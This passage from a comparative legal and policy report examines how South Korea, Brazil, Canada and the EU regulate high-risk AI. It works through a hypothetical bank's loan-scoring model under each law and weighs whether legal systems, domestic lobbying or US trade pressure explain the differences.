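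Brazil's bill has the same weakness. The Senate's text limits a company's fine to 2 percent of its group's revenue in Brazil, up to 50 million reais per infringement. Reports often give the two figures as alternatives, which makes the fine sound larger than it is. The maximum fine equals the assumed cost only when revenue reaches about 8.8 million reais, and the Telekall case shows how small a fine on a small company can be. A multinational with 50 billion reais in Brazilian revenue would face a maximum fine of 0.1 percent of that revenue per infringement.

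The most important thing the calculation leaves out is probably the corrective order. If the Korean ministry suspended a service that earned 50 million won a month, the company would lose more in three weeks than it could pay in fines. The ANPD's experience with Meta also suggests that an order to stop can matter more than a fine. The end of the Korean grace period therefore matters more than the size of the fine, since until then the ministry plans to issue such orders only in extreme cases.

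European costs are also a poor guide to Korean ones. Korea requires less documentation and no conformity assessment, and the ministry has promised to pay part of the cost of testing and certification. The Korean government is trying to lower the cost of compliance (C), while Europe relies on a high fine (F). If a basic risk plan cost a Korean company 2 million won, a fine of 30 million won would be enough to deter a breach whenever the chance of paying it was above about 7 percent. But the ministry would have to fine first breaches, which the act does not allow for high-impact duties.

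Some pressure comes from customers. Korean public bodies must give priority to high-impact products whose makers have carried out an impact assessment, according to Shin & Kim. For a company that sells to schools or hospitals, one lost contract could easily cost more than the fine. A firm that exports to Europe may follow the stricter European rules everywhere, and a bank may refuse to buy software that its maker cannot explain. This pressure is weak when a company sells to domestic private employers who don't ask questions about the product.

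Lawsuits could also make breaking the rules more expensive, if victims can find out what happened and prove it. At the November seminar in Seoul that ZDNet Korea reported on, speakers complained that Korea lacks adequate procedures for deciding who is responsible when an AI system causes harm and for compensating the victims. Brazilian consumers readily sue companies, and PL 2338 would give them rights to rely on, so private claims might enforce some of the rules that the ANPD cannot.

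The Korean penalties make most sense for the duty to tell users that a product runs on AI, the only duty that applies to ordinary AI services and that the ministry can punish immediately. The notice may take one sentence on a screen, and 30 million won is a lot to risk by omitting it. The act is therefore likely to get companies to put up notices once the grace period ends, but it gives them much less reason to pay for the testing and supervision that would make a hiring or lending system fairer.

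## One loan-screening system under four laws

Suppose a bank trains a model on its past loans and uses it to score everyone who applies for a personal loan. A clerk sees the score beside the application and signs each approval or refusal. The bank refuses one applicant, who wants to know why and whether she can challenge the decision.

The case is hypothetical, and the comparison treats all four laws as if they applied in full, although only South Korea's high-impact duties did in December 2026.

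### Whether the bank is a regulated party

The bank builds and uses the model, so under the AI Act it is both provider and deployer, and it has no supplier to share the duties with.

PL 2338 leads to the same result. Under the Senate's text (Brazil's National Congress, 2024), a developer is anyone who builds an AI system to sell or to use in their own service. The bank is also an "applicator" (*aplicador*) because it uses the system in its own name or for its own benefit.

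Canada's amended bill had separate duties for whoever makes a high-impact system available and whoever manages its operations. An operator with reason to believe that nobody had met the first set of duties would have had to meet them itself (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2023), so the bank would have gained little by arguing that it never made its model available to anyone. But the amendments covered only systems in international or interprovincial trade, so a credit union that lent within one province might not have been covered.

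Of the four laws, only South Korea's act gives the bank a serious argument that it is not regulated. The act covers two kinds of AI business, and the definitions of both depend on the word "provide". According to Eichen, a lawyer writing for the privacy association IAPP, a developer develops and provides AI, while an "AI-using business operator" provides products or services using AI obtained from a developer.

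That word is central to the example that the lawyer Kang Ji-won gave at the Seoul seminar in November 2026, of a lender that screens loans with its own AI. According to ZDNet Korea, Kang argued that the lender provides its customers with loans and uses the AI only internally. It could therefore claim that it is neither a developer nor an AI-using operator, and so owes neither the management duties for high-impact AI nor notice to applicants.

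Kang called the lender's reading that the exemption exists out of line with reality, and asked for a clearer definition of who is covered so that companies could not adopt that reading.

The lender's argument is probably wrong, but its lawyers could make it in good faith. The statute names loan assessment as an example of high-impact use, and that example would lose much of its purpose if the act exempted every bank that built its own model. Eichen reads the science ministry's guidelines as letting one company hold both roles if it develops a model and uses it to serve customers. Eichen also thinks the duty to give notice applies to an operator that uses a high-impact system to provide a service, even if customers never deal with the AI directly.

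But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and Korean courts tend to interpret narrowly any rule that imposes a burden. The guidelines also exclude internal use for experiments, testing or "reference", so the bank could argue that its clerk merely refers to the score.

If the bank had bought the same model from a software company, that company would at least have been a developer with its own duties. The gap favours banks that build their own models, although the applicant gets the same score either way. Brazil's definition avoids this gap by expressly including systems that a company applies in its own services.

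### Whether credit scoring is in the top tier

Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's association, notes that credit scoring is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The bank cannot use the exemptions for minor tasks because its model profiles people. Its system could still be exempt if it was in use before 2 December 2027, but only until its design changes significantly. Banks retrain their models regularly, so they will want to know whether retraining on new data alone counts as such a change.

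Brazil's AI bill no longer lists credit scoring as high-risk. The original bill did, and the law firm Campos Thomaz (2023) warned financial technology companies that this would affect them directly. By May 2024 a revised Senate draft had dropped credit scoring from the list, and the consumer group Idec (2024) told the committee that this left a gap. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024 without restoring it. In August 2025 a coalition of more than 50 civil society groups asked the Chamber to put it back. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025) argues that studies show a high risk of unfair discrimination in credit scoring, and that people need credit to exercise other rights.

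The bank's model could still be high-risk under a more general entry, which covers decisions on access to private services "considered essential". The text does not define these services. The bank would argue that legislators removed credit scoring deliberately. A consumer group could reply that legislators kept a general entry wide enough to include it.

Regulators would have to settle the question after public participation and an analysis of the rule's likely effects. For a bank, the main regulator would probably be the Central Bank, which *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) lists among the sectoral authorities. The banking federation Febraban wants a stronger role for the sector's own regulator. Its slides in Câmara dos Deputados' *A Inteligência Artificial no Setor Financeiro* call for that regulator to have full powers over banks' AI, including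 a say in updating the high-risk list. The Central Bank knows lending well, but it has focused mainly on keeping banks stable, and a model that predicts defaults accurately can still treat some groups of applicants unfairly.

Canada's amendments did not name loans either, but their services class would have covered refusing loans and setting interest rates. The Canadian department's explanation also mentioned redlining, which means withholding services from people because of where they live and is best known from mortgage lending.

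### What the clerk's signature changes

The clerk's signature does not change the system's tier in Europe, and it would not have changed it in Canada, where the class covered any use of AI "in matters relating to" the decision. Brazil's text exempts a system that neither influences nor determines the result, but a score presumably influences a clerk who reads it before signing.

The clerk's signature could still leave a Brazilian applicant without a right to a review. *Privacidade em Pauta* (2025), from the industry federation FIEMG, points out that the AI bill's rights to contest a decision and have a human review it apply only to high-risk systems. If regulators decided that credit scoring was not high-risk, the bank could say that she had no right to a review under the AI law because of the tier, or under the data protection law because a clerk had signed.

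In South Korea, the clerk's role may determine whether the high-impact duties apply. Eichen explains that under the ministry's guidelines, a system is generally not high-impact if a person with proper authority substantively reviews its output and makes the final decision. It is more likely to be high-impact if the review is mostly a formality. For decisions such as loans, the company must also consider how much the decision changes a person's rights and whether the harm can be undone. A ruling from the ministry in the bank's favour would not bind a court.

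The bank can therefore avoid the Korean duties in two ways. If its clerk actually reviews each file, the model is probably not high-impact and the bank does not have to give notice, regardless of who built the model. The gap Kang identifies therefore matters most when the clerk's review is a formality, which is also when the applicant most needs protection.

### Oversight in numbers

Suppose the bank receives 12,000 applications a month and has four reviewers, each working 160 hours. These figures are invented too. The time available for each file is:

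(4 reviewers × 160 hours × 60 minutes) ÷ 12,000 files = 3.2 minutes

That is the most they could spend, because it leaves no time for breaks, training or telephone calls. If a quarter of their hours went on other work, they would have 2.4 minutes per file. In three minutes a reviewer can check that the stated income matches a payslip, but would struggle to work out why the model gave a low score to someone who has never missed a payment. Spending ten minutes on each file would take 2,000 hours a month, which would require 13 reviewers instead of four.

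None of the four laws sets a minimum time or a maximum caseload, so none of them would clearly treat 3.2 minutes as adequate, and none rules it out:

- **European Union:** An inspector could argue that clerks without enough time lack the support that Article 26 requires, but would have no figure to cite.
- **Brazil:** Even if the model is high-risk, the bank may use effective alternatives where human supervision would take disproportionate effort, and it could claim that hiring nine more reviewers would.
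- **South Korea:** The ministry's distinction between substantive review and a rubber stamp comes closest to a test of workload, but Eichen's account of it mentions no time limit.
- **Canada:** People would have had to oversee the system "in accordance with the regulations", which the government never wrote.

Brazil's text has one provision that would help an inspector. It requires a company using a high-risk system to document how far human supervision contributed to the system's results. A bank that complied honestly would have to record how little time its clerks had.

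The average review time can also mislead. Suppose the model recommends refusing 30 percent of applicants, or 3,600 people. If the clerks spent half a minute on each of the other 8,400 files, they would have 9.5 minutes for each proposed refusal. The average would still be 3.2 minutes, but the people with the most to lose would get about three times that. A regulator would learn more from how often clerks depart from the score, and how those loans turn out, than from the average time alone.

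### What the bank must document

The bank's compliance file would be longest in Europe, where the bank would have to meet the same technical documentation, self-assessment and registration requirements as the maker of the hiring tool. Article 27 of the AI Act also requires lenders that score individuals to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Most private deployers do not have this duty. Banks can include some of this work in records that financial law already requires.

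To test for discrimination, the bank may need data on applicants' ethnicity or health, which data protection law normally restricts. The AI Act allows such data to be used in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. The European Union's Omnibus lets providers rely on this permission while they are still preparing for the high-risk rules.

In Brazil, a high-risk classification would oblige the bank to document its tests, take measures against bias and carry out an algorithmic impact assessment. The impact assessment's conclusions would be public, apart from trade secrets. But the preliminary assessment that determines a system's tier is voluntary, so a bank that considered its model low-risk might have no record of why. Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants the Chamber to make the preliminary assessment compulsory.

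A Korean bank that accepted the high-impact duties would have to write plans for managing risks, explaining results and protecting users. It would publish the main points on its website and keep the full file for five years. It would have the duties of both developer and operator, and the people overseeing risk would have to be independent of the team that built the model. A bank that relied on the "provide" argument would have to do none of this. According to ZDNet Korea, Kang said some companies were considering their own "medium-risk" group for services that are not high-impact but could still harm consumers.

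AIDA would have required an assessment of the model's possible harms, tests of the measures meant to reduce those harms, and a written accountability framework covering staff roles, training and data. The government left much of the detail to regulations. Canadian banks will still have to document their models under the federal banking supervisor's guideline on model risk, which covers AI and takes effect in May 2027. The guideline is meant to protect banks from bad models, so it helps a rejected applicant only if the error that hurt her also costs the bank money.

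### What the applicant learns and where she can complain

The European applicant would learn the most. The bank must tell her that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about her and, if she asks, explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The EU's revised consumer credit directive, which was due to apply from 20 November 2026, also lets consumers ask a lender for an explanation and a human review whenever automated processing helps assess their creditworthiness. She could therefore ask for both even though a clerk signed the decision. She can complain to the data protection authority and to the authority that enforces the AI Act, which for banks is normally the financial supervisor.

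Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338, would give everyone a right to information about their interactions with AI, whatever the risk tier. The bank might object that the loan applicant never interacted with its model, since she only filled in a form. She would have a right to an explanation of the refusal only if the model was high-risk. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice has partly filled that gap by holding that consumers may ask which personal information went into a credit score and where it came from.

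Despite these limits, Brazil's bill would help her in court. She could complain to the regulator or sue, alone or as part of a group. If how the system works made her case excessively hard to prove, the judge would have to shift the burden of proof to the bank. That rule is not limited to high-risk systems, so it would cover her case even though credit scoring is not on the high-risk list.

In South Korea, if the bank was an operator and its model was high-impact, the bank would have to notify her in advance, which it could do in its terms of service. It would also need procedures for explanations, objections and compensation. If the bank or its model didn't qualify, she would depend on other laws. The Credit Information Act lets people ask a lender to explain an automated evaluation and recalculate it, but only if no employee took part. She could argue that the clerk got involved only after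 the model had evaluated her. She could take a dispute with the bank to the Financial Supervisory Service. She could also report a breach of the AI act to the science ministry, but the ministry is holding off on most investigations for now.

AIDA would not have required the bank to notify the applicant personally. Its notice rule covered people who might mistake an AI system for a human while communicating with it, and she would not have communicated with the scoring system. The bank would have had to publish a plain-language description of the model on its website, and the accompanying privacy bill would have let her ask for an explanation. The amendments gave her no complaint procedure, although the AI and Data Commissioner could have audited the bank on reasonable grounds. If she suspects discrimination, she can already go to the Canadian Human Rights Commission, because federal human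 rights law covers banks.

### The answers compared

The last column shows where the differences come from: the text of the AI law, missing guidance, or other law.

| Question | EU: AI Act | Brazil: Senate text | South Korea: AI Basic Act | Canada: AIDA with 2023 amendments | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the bank a regulated party? | Yes, as provider and deployer | Yes, as developer and applicator | Probably, but it could argue that it provides only loans | Yes, if it lends across provincial borders | Text; missing guidance in Korea |
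| Is the model in the top tier? | Yes | Unclear; credit scoring is not listed, but credit may count as an essential service | Loan assessment is listed, but the effect must also be serious | Yes, as a decision about services | Text; missing guidance in Brazil |
| Does the signature change the tier? | No | No | Yes, if the review is substantive | No | Text; missing guidance in Korea on what counts as substantive |
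| Are 3.2 minutes per file enough? | Does not say | Does not say | Does not say | Left to regulations | Missing guidance in all four |
| What must the bank document? | Full technical file and rights assessment | Tests, human supervision and impact assessment, if high-risk | Plans and a five-year file, if an operator with high-impact AI | Impact assessment, tests and accountability framework | Text; banking law in the EU and Canada |
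| What does the applicant learn? | That the bank uses AI; an explanation on request | That she is interacting with AI; an explanation if high-risk | Advance notice and an explanation, if the duties apply | A general description on the bank's website | Text; credit and privacy law in all four |
| Where can she complain? | Financial supervisor; data protection authority | Regulators or courts, with help on the burden of proof | Science ministry; Financial Supervisory Service | No procedure of her own; human rights commission for discrimination | Text; financial, privacy and human rights law |

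## Whether the legal system or politics explains the results

The bank in the loan example has different duties under each law mainly because legislators chose different texts. South Korea's National Assembly wrote light duties, Brazil's Senate dropped credit scoring from its list, and Canada's government abandoned its bill. Companies also lobbied over these laws, and the United States was pressing all three governments about their digital rules. Comparative lawyers, however, would look for the cause in each country's constitution, courts and legal habits.

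These explanations predict different changes to a borrowed rule. If the legal system is responsible, the rule should change where it meets a local legal obstacle, and change again once lawmakers remove the obstacle. If domestic politics is responsible, changes should match what organised groups asked for, and similar groups should ask for similar changes in countries with different legal systems. If foreign pressure is responsible, changes should come after a foreign government's demand and concern what it demanded.

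### Canada's division of powers

Canada is the best case for the legal-system explanation. The Constitution Act, 1867 gives the federal Parliament power over banking, criminal law, and trade and commerce. The provinces have power over hospitals, education and "property and civil rights", which includes most contracts between employers and workers or shops and customers. Judges have read the federal trade power narrowly since 1881. That year the Privy Council in London, then Canada's final court of appeal, held that the power did not cover the contracts of a particular business within one province. In 1925 the Privy Council left most labour relations to the provinces. Outside the public service, federal labour law covers about 6 percent of Canadian workers, in industries such as banking, telecommunications and interprovincial transport.

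Much of what a European-style high-risk list covers therefore falls under provincial jurisdiction. AIDA's drafters responded by limiting its main duties to AI systems in international or interprovincial trade. A Toronto company selling hiring software across the country would have had federal duties, while a Halifax restaurant chain that built its own tool to choose local cooks might have had none. If an Alberta hospital bought triage software from an Ontario company, federal law could have applied more easily to the seller than to the hospital.

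Canada's Parliament can regulate trade across the whole economy, but only if a law passes a test the Supreme Court set out in 1989. Among other things, judges ask whether the provinces could pass such a law themselves, and whether the scheme would fail if one province stayed out. In 2011 the Court unanimously rejected a proposed national securities law because it would have taken over the day-to-day regulation of the industry, though it accepted that Parliament could deal with risks to the whole financial system. By the same reasoning, federal rules on the most powerful AI models would be easier to defend than federal rules on how a shop hires staff. The provinces can regulate hiring themselves, and since January 2026 Ontario has required employers with at least 25 workers to disclose in public job postings whether they use AI to screen applicants.

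The criminal law power has no such trade limit, but it suits prohibitions better than detailed regulation. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down much of a federal law on fertility clinics. In 2020 it upheld, five to four, a federal ban on forcing people to take genetic tests. AIDA's offences for knowingly releasing a harmful system probably relied on this power.

The EU's powers are also limited, but its power over the internal market let it regulate hiring and credit. Canada's nearest equivalent power is narrower, so a word-for-word copy of the European list would have applied to fewer employers and hospitals. This problem comes from the difference between the legal systems, and a change of government would not have removed it.

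Canada's legal system explains the limited reach of its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) much better than the bill's failure. No court ruled on the bill. The government left out the European bans, although the criminal law power supports those best, and its 2023 amendments named employment and health care, which are provincial subjects. If constitutional worries had driven the drafting, the government would probably have done the opposite. After the bill lapsed, the new government chose not to bring it back.

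### Who changed the Brazilian bill

Brazil's bill changed in stages, so we can see which changes followed whose requests. Zanatta and Rielli, whose organisation helped draft the original bill and campaigned for it, report that in 2021 and 2022 much of the private sector wanted a law of principles without risk tiers. They say businesses lost that argument, but that during 2024 senators dropped the plan for one central AI authority and gave existing sectoral regulators a larger role, which many businesses had wanted.

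On 28 November 2024 the rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, published a version of the bill without its provisions on mass layoffs and on workers' participation in impact assessments. The National Confederation of Industry had asked for these cuts. His version still required regulators to work with the labour ministry on guidelines about job losses, collective bargaining and training. Days later, Gomes rejected amendments from Senator Marcos Rogério that would have removed the whole copyright section and more of the labour provisions.

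Workers and artists thus got opposite results from the same rapporteur within about a week. Brazil's legal system was the same for both, so it cannot explain the difference, but publicity may. The industrial federations opposed the unions. The artists' campaign was led by the singer Marisa Monte, and Caetano Veloso, Chico Buarque and Fernanda Torres signed a letter to senators. When Gomes presented the final report, he could cite support from both the São Paulo industrial federation and a coalition of digital rights groups.

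The worker protections were mostly Brazilian additions. The AI Act requires employers to tell workers about high-risk systems, but it has no rule on mass layoffs and gives workers no part in impact assessments. Cutting the protections therefore brought the bill closer to the AI Act. The committee also deleted a duty on developers of generative AI to identify and reduce foreseeable risks before release. The European Parliament had proposed a similar duty in 2023, and EU negotiators narrowed it to the most powerful models.

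Dropping credit scoring weakened a borrowed rule. CEPA attributes the weakening of some high-risk provisions to industry, and the banking federation endorsed the final text. This is consistent with lobbying, but it does not prove that the banks asked for credit scoring to be dropped.

The fight over copyright continued in the Chamber of Deputies. The Senate's text would require commercial developers to pay for the protected works they train on, publish a summary of those works and leave out any whose owner refuses. According to The Rio Times' *Brazil A.I. Copyright Law Could Deter Investment, Critics Warn*, this is stricter than the law in the EU, Japan or the United States. The EU lets companies mine works commercially unless the owner opts out. The Brazilian Software Association and agribusiness groups want the Chamber to adopt the EU's opt-out rule or delete the copyright section. They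 warn that under the Senate's text, companies would train their models abroad and leave little use for the data centres that Brazil subsidises. Supporters of the text answer that AI companies would otherwise profit from artists' work without paying.

On copyright, industry is asking Brazil to follow Europe's rules more closely. Brazil's legal system helps explain the copyright clause, because existing law already requires permission for nearly every use. It does not explain why the clause survived, since senators had a proposal to delete it and the rapporteur rejected it.

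In *Informação Técnica*, Carneiro and Fernandes, two of the Chamber's legislative advisers, summarised more requests made at a Chamber hearing in September 2025. The telecommunications companies' association wanted its whole sector excluded. IBM wanted companies that follow recognised technical standards to be presumed compliant, a provision found in the European rules but not in the bill. It also objected that the developer of a general model might have to assess risks that only its business customers could control.

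The federal government also asked for changes to the bill. An official from the management ministry, which coordinates AI in public services, said 42 public bodies were already using 117 AI systems. He proposed that decisions on essential services count as high-risk only if the AI acts with a high degree of autonomy and determines a decision that could restrict people's rights. Under his proposal, people would get human review only of fully automated decisions. South Korea's science ministry narrowed its rules in much the same way under a different legal system. Organisations that use AI evidently have similar reasons to prefer such a test wherever they are. The official also wanted to make the preliminary risk assessment compulsory, so he was not simply trying to weaken the bill.

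Brazil also provides a fairly direct test of the legal explanation. The Senate's system of AI regulators had a constitutional defect that posed a real risk to the law. The government's complementary bill of December 2025 offered a remedy, but the Chamber still missed its vote the following May.

### What Washington demanded

Most of the well-documented American pressure on Brazil concerned subjects other than the AI bill. In July 2025 the US government opened an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) announced its findings on 1 June 2026. On digital trade, it objected to court orders that made American social media companies remove political posts, and to policies favouring Brazil's own electronic payment service. The Government of Brazil's *Comments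 on the Notice of Determination Concerning Action Pursuant to Section 301* (2026) rejected the findings and noted that those on digital trade rested only on these two points. In July 2026, USTR (2026) imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain Brazilian goods. Neither USTR announcement mentions the AI bill.

The demands about PL 2338 came from industry. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) represents American technology companies, and its European branch supported Ebers's paper. In July 2024, CCIA (2024) complained that the bill did not distinguish between developers and deployers of high-risk systems. *A report shows that Trump's move to investigate Brazil follows Big Tech's interests* (Viana, 2025) describes a later submission in which the association objected to "excessive reporting obligations" and copyright payments, and asked the US government to monitor the bill. In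 July 2026, CCIA (2026) still listed "burdensome AI regulation" among the issues USTR's findings had not addressed.

The Chamber's vote on another bill is evidence against the idea that Brazilian deputies held back the AI bill for fear of more tariffs. The annual American report on trade barriers, published in March 2026, criticised Brazil's proposed competition law for digital platforms (The Rio Times, 2026). On 1 December, *Brazil's Big Tech Bill Awaits House Vote* (Mann, 2026) reported that the Chamber had still not voted on the competition bill and that American trade pressure was growing. Within two days deputies had approved it, but they left the AI bill waiting. Brazil's data protection law, which also follows a European model, has stayed in force although USTR has called it a trade barrier in several annual reports, as the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 Investigation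 into Brazil’s Acts, Policies, and Practices* notes.

South Korea faced broader demands. In a joint statement in November 2025, it promised that its laws on digital services would not discriminate against American companies. Talks on carrying out that statement continued in February (The Asia Business Daily, *From Tariffs to Regulatory Overhaul*), and The Asia Business Daily reports that USTR restated Korea's pledge in March 2026. The American complaint about AI in the March trade barriers report concerned government purchasing. *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* (The Asia Business Daily, 2026) says USTR accused Korea of shutting American companies out of contracts for AI infrastructure. Korea's trade ministry promised further consultation (Lee, 2026, *South Korea signals continued engagement after US flags data, platform concerns*).

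Much of the pressure on Korea was about a proposed law on online platforms. CSIS's *Where Sovereignty Meets Statecraft* cites a newspaper report that USTR cancelled a meeting over Korea's digital regulations and its treatment of American companies. Lawfare predicted in 2025 that tariff talks and an approaching election would keep the National Assembly from taking up the platform bill soon. That prediction is an inference about timing, and it doesn't separate the effect of the tariff talks from that of the election.

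Foreign pressure in 2025 cannot explain the light duties in the AI Basic Act, because the Assembly passed the act in December 2024, before President Trump returned to office. It could have influenced the grace period and the narrow guideline, which the science ministry prepared during the talks. But Korean companies also wanted lenient rules, and no published foreign demand includes either measure.

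American pressure had a documented effect on Canada's digital services tax. Trump broke off trade talks over the tax in June 2025, and within days Canada announced that it would rescind it so that talks could resume. Global Trade Alert reports that governments took less than half as many steps on such taxes in the eight months after an American memorandum against them as in the eight months before. No similar chain of events connects the United States to the failure of AIDA, which lapsed two weeks before Trump took office. The trade talks may have discouraged the government from reviving AIDA, but in June 2026 the same government introduced a digital safety bill that would regulate American social media and chatbot companies.

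| Place | Documented American demand or complaint | Documented response | Inferred effect on AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Drop the digital services tax | Canada rescinded it in June 2025 | Trade talks discouraged a new AIDA |
| South Korea | Treat American companies equally in digital laws and AI purchasing | A pledge in 2025 and further talks | Talks encouraged the grace period and narrow guideline |
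| Brazil | Change court orders and payment rules; industry also objected to PL 2338 | Brazil rejected the official findings | Fear of tariffs delayed PL 2338 |
| EU | The AI Act is a trade barrier | None shown to follow from the complaint | Pressure contributed to the postponement |

The last row counts against blaming American pressure for the weak copies. St. Louis (2026), a critic of American trade policy at the consumer group Public Citizen, says in *Trump's Updated "Special Book"* that the trade barriers report listed the AI Act in both 2025 and 2026. The report also criticised AI policies in five other jurisdictions, mostly for favouring local industry. The EU was thus the clearest target of American complaints about AI regulation, yet it kept stricter duties than any of the three borrowers. Its larger market may have made American pressure easier to resist.

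### What Europe's own delay proves

The EU postponed its high-risk rules even though it wrote them itself, so rules can be delayed for reasons other than being foreign. A late start in Brazil or South Korea is therefore weak evidence that copying the rules failed.

A short calculation shows how weak. Evidence should change someone's view according to how much more likely it is under one explanation than the other:

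odds after = odds before × P(delay if the law fits badly) ÷ P(delay if it fits well)

Suppose 90 percent of AI laws that fit badly run late, and so do 80 percent of those that fit well. For someone who thought a borrowed law had a 50 percent chance of fitting badly, learning that it was late would raise that chance to only about 53 percent (odds of 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125 to 1). The 90 and 80 percent figures are invented, but Europe's delay is a reason to think that laws that fit well often run late too.

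One objection is that the EU only postponed its duties, while the countries that copied its rules changed theirs permanently. Most of the EU's duties will still apply later, but a Korean employer may never face comparable ones.

The objection is strongest for South Korea. The Assembly left out the banned tier and the pre-sale assessment nearly a year before the European Commission proposed any delay, so it was not following a European retreat. The ministry then excluded most systems in which a person takes part in the decision. Unlike a grace period, which can end on a set date, these omissions will last until someone changes the law or the guideline.

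Brazil fits the pattern less well. Its Senate dropped credit scoring, an entry borrowed from Europe, but most of the late cuts were to provisions that Europe did not have. The bill also kept a right to human review that the AI Act lacks. In Canada, the 2023 amendments brought AIDA closer to the European text, but the whole bill then lapsed, and the government abandoned those duties without first weakening them.

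Europe did narrow some of its duties in the Omnibus, most clearly for machinery. The objection also compares an amendment to an existing law with the drafting of new ones. While the EU was still drafting its law, legislators added exemptions from the high-risk class as well as new duties. Changing a bill is easier than cutting duties from a law that three institutions have already negotiated, which may partly explain why Europe's duties survived.

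The distinction between postponing and changing is still useful because it shows where a borrowed law gives people less protection. It does not show why, since a constitutional limit, a domestic lobby or a foreign threat could each lead a legislature to remove the same duty.

### Where each explanation struggles

Domestic politics explains more of the record than the alternatives, but it does not explain why AIDA's duties stopped at interprovincial trade, a limit any Canadian government would have had to consider. A simple version, in which the richest lobby wins, also fails in Brazil, where artists kept a copyright section that large technology companies opposed. Expanding the explanation to include celebrities, unions and public opinion makes it as hard to disprove as Teubner's account of legal irritants, because some group will have wanted almost any outcome.

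The legal system explains South Korea's penalties least well. Korean law already allows fines tied to a company's turnover, and the privacy commission has imposed them, so the AI act's low cap on fines was a choice. Foreign pressure is least able to explain AIDA's lapse and the original Korean text, because both came before the demands that supposedly caused them.

Some causes may also have affected every country at once. The EU, Canada and Colorado all delayed or dropped high-risk rules in 2025 and 2026, while governments worried about falling behind in AI. Researchers who study only the places that copied the rules could mistake the effects of this shared worry for a problem with copying. They would also miss countries such as Japan and the United Kingdom, which considered the European model and chose something else.

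Three main borrowers are too few to separate legal from political causes statistically. They differ in wealth, constitution, industry and dependence on American trade, and only South Korea's law is in force. Separating causes was difficult even in the transplant-effect study, which covered 49 countries. Dated drafts and recorded requests are more useful because they can show who asked for a change and whether it was then made. They cannot reveal private threats or concessions that a minister made before anyone asked.

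None of this evidence measures harm. No one has published comparable measures of unfair AI hiring or lending in Korea from before and after January 2026, so nobody can tell whether the act reduced it. Researchers could still create a baseline before the ministry starts enforcing the act by sending employers matched applications that differ only in age or sex, then repeat the test a year later. Comparing employers that use fully automated screening with those that leave the choice to a recruiter would help separate the law's effect from general changes in the software. European researchers have until December 2027 to create a similar baseline.

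## What a country can change when it borrows

A legislature that wants rules for risky AI can choose how much of the European system to adopt. It can copy the tiers and build the institutions they need, leave each area to an existing regulator, attach tiers to a procedure officials already follow, amend older laws, or do without tiers. Each option has drawbacks, and each would fail in ways that outsiders could notice within a few years.

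### Copying the whole system

Copying closely makes the most sense for a country whose companies sell mainly to Europe. Those companies will have to document and test their systems for European customers anyway, and regulators at home could consult European guidelines and court judgments on the same wording. A general law also covers hiring software in any workplace, whether a bank, a hospital or a restaurant.

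The borrowing country would have to recruit inspectors, write or adopt technical standards, and find specialists who can assess products. It could save money by accepting European standards and certificates, but it would then depend on Europe's timetable. European tests might also overlook groups that face discrimination mainly in the borrowing country. Signs of failure would be start dates that pass with no standards in place, or an authority that has inspected nobody after two or three years.

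In *Regulation of artificial intelligence*, Serra, Scafuto and Serra Vieira (2025) argue that Brazil risks this kind of failure. They compared AI policies in eight jurisdictions and concluded that regulation depends on the institutions behind it. In their account, Brazil copied Europe partly to gain legitimacy, but its data protection authority (ANPD) lacked the money, technical staff and autonomy to enforce such rules. They recommend strengthening institutions and phasing in the duties.

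The study draws on laws and policy documents, so it cannot show how companies or regulators behaved. It counts Chile among the flexible models that support innovation, although Chile's government proposed a close copy of the European tiers in 2024. Its advice to build institutions before writing ambitious rules also fits the cases only partly. Brazil had no data protection authority until it passed a data protection law, and within a few years that authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts. South Korea had capable regulators and still wrote a weak AI law. The study supports phasing in duties, perhaps starting with hiring and public benefits, more than it supports waiting for strong institutions.

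### What international bodies can supply

A country without European standards can use international ones. Two international standards organisations published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It describes how an organisation should manage its AI, including who is responsible and how to assess risks, and an outside auditor can certify that a company follows it. Park lists four steps in the voluntary American framework from NIST: governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk.

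An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages AI, not how accurate a particular hiring tool is. It also creates no presumption of compliance unless a legislature provides for one. Park hopes that international standards will give regulators common ways to measure risk, so that they can accept one another's test results. That could work well for the error rate of a face-recognition system, but common measures would not settle how much worse a hiring tool may treat older applicants.

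The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and Canada signed in February 2025. Governments that ratify the convention promise to assess risks, provide remedies when AI systems violate human rights, and give oversight bodies independence, powers, expertise and resources. The promise of independence would make it harder for a government to defend putting one ministry in charge of both promoting and policing AI.

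The convention is a weak substitute for the European courts. Governments report to a conference of the parties, which cannot issue binding judgments, and a rejected loan applicant could not sue under the convention in the European Court of Human Rights. Governments may also deal with private companies in other ways instead of applying the convention's duties to them directly. A country that ratifies the convention makes a public commitment that critics can cite, but its own judges still have to decide what "appropriate" accuracy means.

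### Leaving each area to its own regulator

A legislature can keep the tiers and let the regulators of banks, hospitals and telephone companies apply them. These regulators know their industries and already have inspectors. Brazil's bill would work this way, with the data protection authority (ANPD) as coordinator. Several Brazilian regulators have started without the bill.

The telecommunications agency, Anatel, acted first, in April 2025. According to TozziniFreire, operators must follow Anatel's AI principles in everything from network management to automated customer service. The Federal Council of Medicine adopted its AI resolution in February 2026 and gave hospitals and clinics six months to prepare. The resolution leaves diagnosis to physicians and requires medical institutions that develop or buy AI to set up internal procedures for safety, quality and ethics. In July the securities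 regulator created a technology division to write guidelines on advanced analytical tools, but brokers have no new duties so far.

The ANPD's sandbox has mostly produced knowledge about methods. One participant tests its software on synthetic data to avoid exposing real people's data, and another replaces identifying details with codes and works in a secure environment. The ANPD planned to examine security, transparency and data governance in later cycles before the sandbox closed in December 2026.

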